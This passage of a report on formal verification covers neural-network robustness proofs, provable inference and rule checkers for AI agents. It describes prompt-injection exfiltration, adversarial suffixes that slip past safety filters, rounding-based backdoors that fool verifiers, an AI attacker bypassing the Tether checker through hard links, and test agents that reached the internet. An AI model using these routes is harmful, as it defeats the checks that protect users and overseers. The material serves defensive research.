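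Even then, users have to trust the hardware and the logic of the proof checker. A physical chip can break or differ from its description, as Fetzer insisted. Kurt Gödel published a theorem in 1931 showing that a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A proof that a checker never accepts a contradiction therefore has to assume something beyond the checker's own logic. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports progress towards such a proof for Lean.

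### From counting faults to measuring failure rates

These studies are good evidence about where faults remain, but they do not show how often verified software fails in use. The number of bugs found depends on where and how hard people looked. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the 16 bugs they found in verified systems with the 555 in their sample of reports on unverified systems, which had far more features and users.

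The lean-zip test found no memory errors in 105.8 million runs. By the rule used earlier for failure-free tests, this gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 35 million runs for inputs like those the fuzzers generated. Fuzzers are designed to generate unusual inputs, so the rate could be much lower for the files people normally open. It could also be higher for files made by an attacker who knows the code.

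Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that Fonseca and colleagues had made the wrong comparison. He wanted to know which method produces the most reliable software for the same resources. Answering this would take an experiment in which teams with equal budgets build the same system, some using proof and others using tests and reviews.

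Comparing verified software with structures would require records like those behind the American figures on bridge collapses. A register would have to list the verified programs in service, how long each has run and every serious failure, with "serious" defined as, for example, a death or the loss of a service for a day. It should include failures caused by hardware, operators and unproved code, since the bridge figures include collapses caused by floods and ship collisions. It should also record which layer of the trusted base was at fault.

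It would take about 14,000 program-years without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that verified programs fail less often than American bridges, of which about 1 in 4,700 fail each year. A million copies of a program accumulate more than 2,700 program-years in a day, and some programs have many millions of copies, so a popular program could reach 14,000 in a day. But all the copies share the same design faults, whereas most bridges have their own foundations, river and traffic. The register would therefore have to count failures per design as well as per copy, and include many different verified programs.

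## What can be proved about a neural network

A neural network is a program, but proving its code correct achieves little. The network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The most common function, ReLU, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

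A few dozen lines of code can run a neural network, and a programmer could prove that they multiply and add correctly. But the same proof would apply to a network that recognises pedestrians and to one with random weights. Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky observe in *Formal methods and software engineering for DL* (2019) that a network's behaviour depends mostly on its numerical values, so following the order in which its instructions run does not help much. A programmer who writes a binary search knows why it works and can express the reason as an invariant. Training adjusts a network's weights, often billions of them, until the network makes few mistakes on a set of examples, without anyone having to know why the final values work.

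Specifications are also hard to write. A specification for a pedestrian detector would have to state which grids of pixel values show a pedestrian, and someone who could write that would have little need for a neural network. "A helpful answer" is even harder to specify because people disagree about what is helpful. Some tasks are easier to specify. Hains and colleagues contrast image recognition with aircraft collision avoidance, which has well-defined safety rules.

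### Certified robustness

When nobody can define the right answer, researchers often prove that a network's output stays acceptable for every input within a small, stated distance of a given one, usually a test picture that a person has labelled. This is called certified robustness. A slight change in brightness does not change whether a picture shows a pedestrian or a lamp post, so if the network classifies the original correctly, the proof shows that it also classifies every altered copy within that distance correctly.

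Such a proof covers a huge number of inputs. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. If every number can change by up to 2 in either direction, one picture has up to 5³⁰⁷² altered copies, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

Robustness is a weak specification by itself, because a network that answers "cat" to every picture is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change affects the answer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give figures for some of the best classifiers trained to be certifiable:

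| Pictures | Largest change to each number | Accuracy on the originals | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 out of 255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but an attacker can change most of their answers with alterations that people barely notice. Designers who want proof that small alterations won't change a network's answer have to accept lower accuracy, much as SPARK programmers give up features of Ada to make proof easier.

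The certificates apply only to the test pictures. For a new photograph from a car's camera, a verifier could show that the network's answer is stable for similar photographs, but not that the answer is right.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

This network has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y  = h1 - h2 + 0.3
```

Suppose a positive y means "safe". For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, y is 0.3. The task is to prove that y stays positive if each input changes by up to 0.1, so that x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1.

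The simplest method keeps a range for each quantity, like the basic static analysis described earlier. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between 0.8 and 1.2. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so h1 and h2 have the same range. The method then places y between 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.3 = −0.1 and 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7. This range includes negative numbers, so the method cannot prove that y is never negative.

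It fails because it allows h1 to be at its lowest while h2 is at its highest. This is impossible, since h1 is 0.8 only when x1 is 0.9, and h2 is 1.2 only when x1 is 1.1. A verifier can avoid the problem by keeping the formulas instead of just the ranges. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers, so

y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.3 = 2·x2 + 0.3

This lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so y is always positive.

### Splitting into cases

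The exact calculation was easy because neither ReLU could receive a negative number. Suppose instead that x1 can be anything from 0 to 0.4. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 then range from −0.1 to 0.5, so each ReLU may either pass on its input or return 0. A verifier can consider the four combinations separately, because each has a simple formula:

| h1 | h2 | y | Smallest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes on its input | passes on its input | 2·x2 + 0.3 | 0.1 |
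| passes on its input | returns 0 | x1 + x2 + 0.3 | 0.3 |
| returns 0 | passes on its input | −x1 + x2 + 0.3 | 0.1 |
| returns 0 | returns 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The output is positive in every case, which completes the proof. But n neurons can require 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

No known method avoids this growth for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network could therefore be used to solve many famously hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

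The problem is this hard because ReLUs can compute logical clauses. If a, b and c are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), then 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) computes "a or b or not c", since it is 0 when c is true and both a and b are false, and 1 otherwise. A network can add up many such clauses, and its output can equal the number of clauses exactly when all of them can be true at once. Deciding whether they can is a standard NP-complete problem.

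Katz and colleagues' tool, Reluplex, often does much better than the worst case. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints, by allowing neurons' values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily during the search. It splits a neuron into two cases only when it cannot make progress otherwise.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled only 10 to 20 neurons. The network uses the speed and course of the aircraft and a nearby intruder to advise the aircraft to turn or to report that it is clear of conflict. They proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away. The inputs have physical meanings, so this proof covers a range of flight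 situations instead of small changes to one example.

### Tighter bounds

Later tools reduced the number of cases by calculating better bounds. They enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. If a ReLU's input z ranges from −0.1 to 0.5, its output is never above (5/6)(z + 0.1) and never below αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example with x1 between 0 and 0.4, using the lower line for h1 and the upper line for h2 gives

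y ≥ α(x1 + x2) − (5/6)(x1 − x2 + 0.1) + 0.3

With α = 0, the right-hand side can be as low as −0.2, which is no better than using ranges. With α = 5/6, x1 cancels out and the lowest value is 0.05. This is less than the true minimum of 0.1, but it proves that y is positive without splitting into cases.

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, adjusts values such as α throughout the network to tighten its bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits a neuron into two cases and calculates bounds for each.

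These methods have made verification much faster. Verifying properties of the ACAS Xu networks originally took anywhere from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

### The 2026 verification competition

Those results come from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues reported for 2025 in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. A tool could solve a problem by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample.

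The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The table gives the winner's results on some of the tasks:

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
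| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| TinyImageNet pictures | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGGNet16 picture classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone does not determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved every problem about VGGNet16, the largest network, but left 77 of the 200 problems about much smaller transformers unsolved. The 94% also depends on which problems people submitted, since almost a third were about the tiny sentence filters. The winner solved only 38 of 60 problems about the certifiable picture classifiers described earlier, though many of those problems were chosen because they were difficult.

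Some of the reported proofs may be wrong, because the organisers treat a claimed proof as false only if they have a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, and it got full marks on them because nobody found a counterexample. Ten of its answers to other problems counted as incorrect.

The organisers partly guard against this by using 100 networks, built from logical formulas, for which they know the right answers. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that others can check.

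### Certificates from random samples

Bounds tend to become looser with every layer, which makes them less useful for very deep networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter avoided this problem in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They added random noise to many copies of a picture, had a network classify each copy, and took the most common answer. Their guarantee applies to that answer.

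Suppose that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the network answers "dog" for a share p of all possible noisy copies. If an attacker alters the picture, the noisy copies change too, but the old and new distributions still overlap. Even if the network's answers were arranged in the worst possible way, "dog" would keep its majority for any alteration smaller than

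R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. An attacker could use an alteration of this size to change one pixel noticeably. Spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical picture from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it would change each number by less than half of one brightness level.

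The method needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test pictures against alterations of up to 0.5. They had to estimate p from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong, so the result is a statistical guarantee rather than a proof. It still covers far more alterations than anyone could test.

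### Transformers and language models

Language models such as Claude are transformers, which use attention to calculate how much each part of the input should affect the others. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so uncertainty grows quickly. If two numbers each lie between 0.8 and 1.2, their product can be from 0.64 to 1.44, a range twice as wide.

A small change to a text is also hard to define. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a different wording can preserve it. Robin Jia and colleagues (2019) defined the allowed changes by listing similar words that could replace each word. A 20-word sentence with five choices for each word has about 10¹⁴ versions. They used interval bounds to train small networks to judge whether film reviews were positive. These networks classified about 75% of the reviews correctly even when an attacker chose among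 the listed words, compared with 8% for networks trained normally.

A separate language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers for the competition's sentence filters. One filter detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The specification requires the filter to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains several rewordings of a question. This property was false in 662 of the 1,080 problems. Even when it is true, a new wording may fall outside the box, and nobody has verified the model that produces the numbers.

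For large language models, it can be easier to prove something about the software around the model. Attackers sometimes add a string of meaningless text to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proposed running the filter on the whole prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing from 1 to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from the end. The system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

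The system checks 21 versions of each prompt, with zero to 20 tokens removed from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them as harmful. If the filter recognises a request as harmful, an attacker cannot get it through by adding up to 20 tokens at the end, because one of the versions checked is the original request. This proof works for a filter of any size. It does not show that the filter recognises every harmful request, and an attacker can still reword a request in a way the filter may not recognise. Checking more versions also makes the system more likely to reject harmless prompts.

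### Proofs based on how a network works

A better understanding of a network can make proofs about it shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list. A computer can test all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but there are more than 10¹⁸ possible lists of ten.

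Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that these transformers pay most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. They could therefore calculate separately how much more attention the network pays to larger numbers and how reliably it copies the number it attends to. Combining the two results gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all possible lists. The computation this takes grows roughly with the cube of the number of possible values, whereas exhaustive testing takes 64 times as much computation for each extra number in the list.

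"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave stronger guarantees. The main obstacle was small, unexplained irregularities in the weights. A proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way, which weakens the guarantee.

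Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to networks that had learned the multiplication table of a mathematical group. They proved that 45% of these networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time exhaustive testing would take.

Deployed language models are much larger. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers have fewer than 10,000 parameters. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion, more than five million times as many as the competition's vision transformers. Faster computers alone will not overcome this difference in size, because a useful proof also needs regularities that hold throughout the network.

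### When computer arithmetic breaks a proof

Many verifiers prove things about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a running network rounds its results. In the common 32-bit format for decimals, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the extra digit. As a result, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0 and (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 gives 1, although both equal 1 with real numbers.

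Because of rounding errors, a network can misclassify a picture that a verifier has proved it will classify correctly. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) found such pictures by looking for cases so close to the limit of what the verifier could certify that a tiny rounding error changed the result. Dániel Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks with a hidden backdoor that a verifier missed because of rounding in its own calculations.

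Some verifiers allow for their own rounding, so their bounds contain the result that exact arithmetic would give. Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this is not enough, because the deployed network may produce a different result. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and then depart from the verified behavior. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Certificates from random samples have a similar weakness. Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein (2023) gave a simple example in which the certified radius was 1.26, but changing the input by 0.8 changed the answer.

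The competition's organisers have faced the same problem. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so the rules could accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. In 2026 they required counterexamples to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and calculated the network's output with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

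Most of these failures involved networks or inputs that researchers had chosen in order to exploit rounding. A safety margin can protect an ordinary network, as it does a beam. The small network above outputs at least 0.1 over the ranges considered, and rounding would change that output by less than a millionth. For a deep network, the worst possible rounding error is much harder to bound, and the bound may exceed the margin.

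### Proving which model produced a reply

A correct proof about a network is of little use if a company runs a different one, and users of an AI service usually cannot tell which network is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions that a routing service could secretly substitute another model to save money, or an attacker could alter the replies. According to the workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026*, auditors also want to know whether the model in use is the one that independent evaluators tested.

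FlashProve, the Anthropic prototype described earlier, lets a provider prove that a reply came from a particular model. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights. It then sends each reply with a short cryptographic proof, called a zkSNARK, that the committed model produced that reply. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

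Checking a calculation can take less work than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a table C. A checker can choose a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A and B again. If C is wrong, each random list has at least a 50% chance of revealing the error, so the chance that a wrong C passes 40 of these checks is less than one in a trillion. Systems like FlashProve use much more elaborate random checks.

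Anthropic tested FlashProve on a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick. The costs below come from Help Net Security and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026):

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, which covers about 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor |
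| Sending a proof | about 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |

Producing the proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-processor time as processing the same text normally. That is too much computation for every reply but could be practical for occasional checks. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

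FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many conversations contain. It also uses whole numbers and chooses tokens predictably, whereas commercial services normally use rounded decimals and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that, in a test of 192 replies produced with ordinary decimal arithmetic, none matched the whole-number model's preferred token at every position. A provider would therefore have to change how it runs a model or accept a looser check that proves less.

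FlashProve works on such a large model because each proof covers one calculation, whereas a proof of robustness has to cover every permitted input. A FlashProve proof is like the paperwork that links the steel in a bridge to the batch the supplier tested. It does not show that the reply is true or safe.

### A useful specification for a large model

A specification for a large model has to be precise enough for a computer to check whether an output violates it, and strict enough to rule out a useless model. "Never help anyone build a weapon" is not precise enough, because whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows. A computer can check "Never write more than 500 words", but a model that always returned an empty reply would satisfy it.

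Some rules compare a network's answers to related inputs, without defining the right answer. A model that scores job applications should give the same score if only the applicant's name changes, and one that assesses loans should not lower a score because the applicant earns more. The competition's new specification language can express rules about several runs of the same network, and one new task uses it to test whether the collision-avoidance networks respond in a consistent direction when an input changes. A model that gave everyone the same score would satisfy both applicant rules, so users would still have to measure its accuracy separately.

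Another option is to use a second network to classify the replies. The specification might require that a fixed classifier flag fewer than one in a million replies to prompts drawn from a stated source. By the rule used earlier for failure-free tests, three million prompts without a flag would show this with 95% confidence. But the classifier's mistakes would become part of the specification, and people may use the model with very different prompts.

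The most useful specifications at present concern a model's individual outputs. When Claude writes a formal proof, a proof checker can accept or reject it, so nobody needs to prove anything about Claude's weights. Developers can also specify which actions an AI agent may take and have ordinary software block the rest, although predicting the consequences of those actions would also require a model of the world. No program can reliably decide whether medical advice or a reply to someone in distress is good, so developers still have to rely on testing and human judgement for these uses.

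## What can be proved about an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, files or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Nobody can yet prove that such a model will never choose a harmful action, but the model only produces text. Ordinary software reads that text and calls the tools, and it can check each action before carrying it out. Researchers therefore try instead to prove that this software never allows an action that breaks a stated rule.

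*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, recommends treating the model as untrusted. One reason is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. Models do not reliably distinguish these instructions from the user's. A proof about the surrounding software holds even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a result of this kind for every sequence of actions a model could propose, so it assumes nothing about how the model behaves.

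### What such a proof needs

The proof depends on five things:

- a formal policy, which states exactly which actions the agent may take;
- a description of each tool, including everything that a call to it can change;
- a record of where each piece of data came from;
- a checker that the agent cannot bypass;
- a description of the surroundings, such as which email addresses belong to the company.

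Tool descriptions are easy to get wrong. Erik Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete the files foo.txt and bar.txt. The agent could do this in one step by deleting every file whose name ends in ".txt", and this plan provably meets a specification that requires only that the two files be gone. The specification also needs a frame condition stating that all other files stay unchanged. A shell is much harder to describe, because a short command can start a program that reads and sends almost anything.

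Permission to use a tool is too coarse a rule. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it send sensitive data in a plausible message. The checker therefore needs a record of where the data in the message came from.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) names two conditions that the software must meet for a policy to work in practice. Every action must pass through the checker before it has any outside effect, and the facts that the checker receives must be true. A proof about the policy alone does not show that either condition holds.

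### A worked example: the mail agent

Suppose a company lets an agent read documents, save and copy files, and send email, under the rule that nothing from the client folder leaves the company. The checker keeps a label, either Client or Open, for every document and email, and for the agent's memory, meaning all the text currently in the model's input. At the start, everything in the client folder is labeled Client, and everything else, including the empty memory, is labeled Open.

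| Action | When the checker allows it | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Read a document or email | always | the memory becomes Client if the item is Client |
| Save text from memory | always | the file becomes Client if the memory is Client |
| Copy a document | always | the copy becomes Client if the original or the memory is Client |
| Send email inside the company | always | the email becomes Client if the memory or an attachment is Client |
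| Send email outside the company | only if the memory and all attachments are Open | none |

Anything that the agent puts into the client folder also becomes Client, and no action turns a Client label back to Open.

A stranger's email might tell the agent to forward the client list. If the agent opens the list, its memory is labelled Client and the checker blocks the email to the stranger. The agent might instead copy the list to notes.txt without opening it and attach the copy. Its memory stays labelled Open, but the copy is labelled Client, so the checker blocks this email too.

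To prove that the rule always holds, one uses an invariant with two clauses:

- every document, email or memory that contains material from the client folder has the label Client;
- no material from the client folder has left the company.

Both clauses are true at the start if nobody has already copied client material elsewhere or sent it out. If they are true after some number of actions and the checker refuses the next one, nothing changes, so they remain true.

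After the agent reads a document, its memory can contain client material only if the memory or the document already did. By the first clause, whichever contained it had the label Client, so the memory now has that label too. The same reasoning applies to saving, copying and sending email inside the company.

The checker allows an email to an outside address only if the memory and all the attachments are Open. By the first clause, none of them contains client material, so the email doesn't either, and the second clause remains true.

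By induction, both clauses hold after any number of actions in any order. The proof is similar to the one for binary search, with each action in place of one pass through the loop. It does not depend on why the model chooses an action, so it also holds for a model that does whatever a stranger tells it.

But the rule also blocks harmless emails. Once the agent has opened a client document, it cannot email a supplier to postpone a meeting. The company could clear the agent's memory before each task, which helps unless the task needs both client documents and outside email. It could also let a person approve particular emails, but the proof would not cover those.

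Palumbo and colleagues use a less restrictive rule, which blocks a message to someone outside the company only if it depends on both sensitive data and untrusted text. An employee could ask the agent to send a client report to the client, as long as no untrusted text had influenced the message. On AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks and prompt-injection attacks, they report that the rule protects about as well as ordinary data tracking and lets the agent complete substantially more tasks. The guarantee is different, however, because client material can now leave the company.

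Even the strict rule permits much harm. The agent could email a supplier that the company has paid an invoice when it has not, and the checker would allow it because the email contains nothing from the client folder. The agent could also delete the client folder, since nothing would leave the company. If an employee's address automatically forwards mail to a private account, client material could get out because the description of the surroundings was wrong.

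### Checking a plan before it runs

Meijer's main proposal is that the model write its whole plan before it sees any untrusted data. In his example, a user asks for a summary of her emails, one of which contains an instruction to send the summary to an outside address. An agent that chooses its next step after reading the emails may follow that instruction. If the agent has already committed to fetching the emails, summarising them and showing the result, the malicious email can distort the summary but cannot add a step that sends it.

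A malicious instruction might still get into the plan through a tool's description or the user's request, so before the plan runs, a static analysis checks whether any path leads from the fetched emails to an outside recipient. Meijer acknowledges that nobody had formally measured how planning ahead affects an agent's usefulness. In a later talk, *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (2026), he proposes that agents supply with each plan a safety proof that a machine can check.

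CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines planning with data tracking. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against the policy.

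Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him a message. An attacker who posts a false address for Bob cannot change the plan, but can change the address that the second model extracts. A rule that recipients' addresses must come from a trusted source keeps the message from going to the attacker, but it also keeps the agent from completing the task when the address in the channel is genuine.

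Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks (51%) without any attacks. In 22 of the 48 failures, the plan was allowed to run but did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model might fix these. In at least 17 others, the policy blocked a harmless task, and a stronger model would help only if it found a plan that the policy permits.

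CaMeL checks each call as the plan runs. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the plan into a finite model and uses a model checker to examine every path through it before it runs. It can therefore require that something eventually happens, for example that an agent that opens a ticket for a security incident later resolves it or passes it to a specialist. A checker that examines only the actions so far cannot enforce such a rule, because the agent might still take the required action later. However, CaMeLoT could fully express only 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies. Others depend on facts that nobody knows until the plan runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

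### Checking actions as they happen

Coding agents often cannot plan all their commands in advance, because each one depends on the result of the last. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker from Google DeepMind for agents that use a shell. The checker runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy allows every action, the checker makes the changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

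Tether tracks data cautiously. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes the second file may contain data from the first. The policy has 24 rules, written in Lean. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the policy for action sequences of any length. One is that data labeled Secret never enters the agent's memory if none was there at the start.

They tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents, some of which had a harmful side task. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which a language model judges each action:

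| Checker | Attacks stopped, out of 344 | Harmless runs interrupted, out of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

These results probably overstate how well Tether works. The researchers refined its policy using runs from the same benchmarks, and they counted only runs in which Tether could model every action, which excluded runs with database queries or background programs. They estimate that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require someone or something to judge the content, so no formal checker could handle them. Replaying old runs also cannot show whether an agent would have found another way to finish its task after a refusal.

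The translation from system calls to actions is part of Tether's trusted base. The researchers tested an early version with an AI attacker, which succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether did not track hard links, which give one file several names. After repairs, the attacker no longer succeeded. The proofs about the policy start from the translated actions, so they did not reveal these gaps.

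In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a checker that compares each of an agent's tool calls with rules written in Lean. They proved that its decisions agree with a separate mathematical definition of what the rules mean. They also measured how many tasks agents completed on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Five models completed 72.7% of tasks without the checker and 68.9% with it. When the checker also explained each refusal, they completed 70.9%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

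Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls in 1,390 runs. With it they made none, which is expected because the same policy both defines and blocks forbidden calls. A language model also judged the agents' behaviour against the companies' full written policies, only part of which the researchers had formalised. It reported violations in 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and its explanations, though some of these reports were mistaken.

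Task completion fell much more on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents, where the policy let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of attacks that put a harmful instruction directly in the prompt fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Agents still completed about 75% of the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes. The guarantee therefore has little effect on task completion when the policy permits the actions a task needs. A policy for agents that must also make changes would have to distinguish good changes from bad ones.

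### Commercial policy engines

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that companies can buy a checker of this kind. A gateway between the agent and its tools blocks every call unless a policy allows it. Administrators write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language, or describe them in English for a language model to translate. The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it, so an agent with another route to a tool can avoid the policy.

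Cedar leaves out loops and memory of past requests so that software can analyse its policies mathematically. The analysis can prove, for instance, that a refund rule will never allow a refund because it requires the customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In an AWS example, the new version of a discount rule looks stricter because it adds a condition, but the condition narrows an exception, so the rule allows more discounts. The analysis detects this, but the company still has to decide whether it wanted the change. AWS also built a formal model of Cedar itself in Lean and proved safety and security properties of its components.

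The mail agent's rule may allow an email before the agent opens a client document and forbid the same email afterwards. A Cedar policy cannot express this rule by itself because it keeps no record of the agent's earlier calls. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to those calls.

Such rules can have loopholes. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a policy that limits an agent's transfers to $5,000 in total. If the policy adds up only completed transfers, an agent can request three transfers of $2,000 at the same time, and all three will go through because none has finished when the policy checks them. Adding up requested transfers instead blocks the third.

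Dogwood's rules about history also lack Cedar's mathematical analysis. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these rules apply to the history of one session, so a rule could miss a client document that the agent copied in an earlier session. Sistla and colleagues add that Dogwood keeps no lasting labels on files and can follow data through only a fixed number of copies. Tether's labels avoid that limit, but Tether is a research prototype.

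### Checking that isolation is real

Many safety arguments assume that an agent under test cannot reach the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which that assumption was false. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test environments connected. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

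A proof that an agent cannot affect outside computers would normally assume that the agent's environment is isolated. If that assumption is false, the proof could be valid and still give no protection. Testers can check the isolation by trying to connect to outside addresses from within the environment before each test, and by monitoring the network for unexpected traffic during it. Similarly, site inspectors check that the bracing assumed in a beam calculation is in place.

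### Which harms can be written as rules

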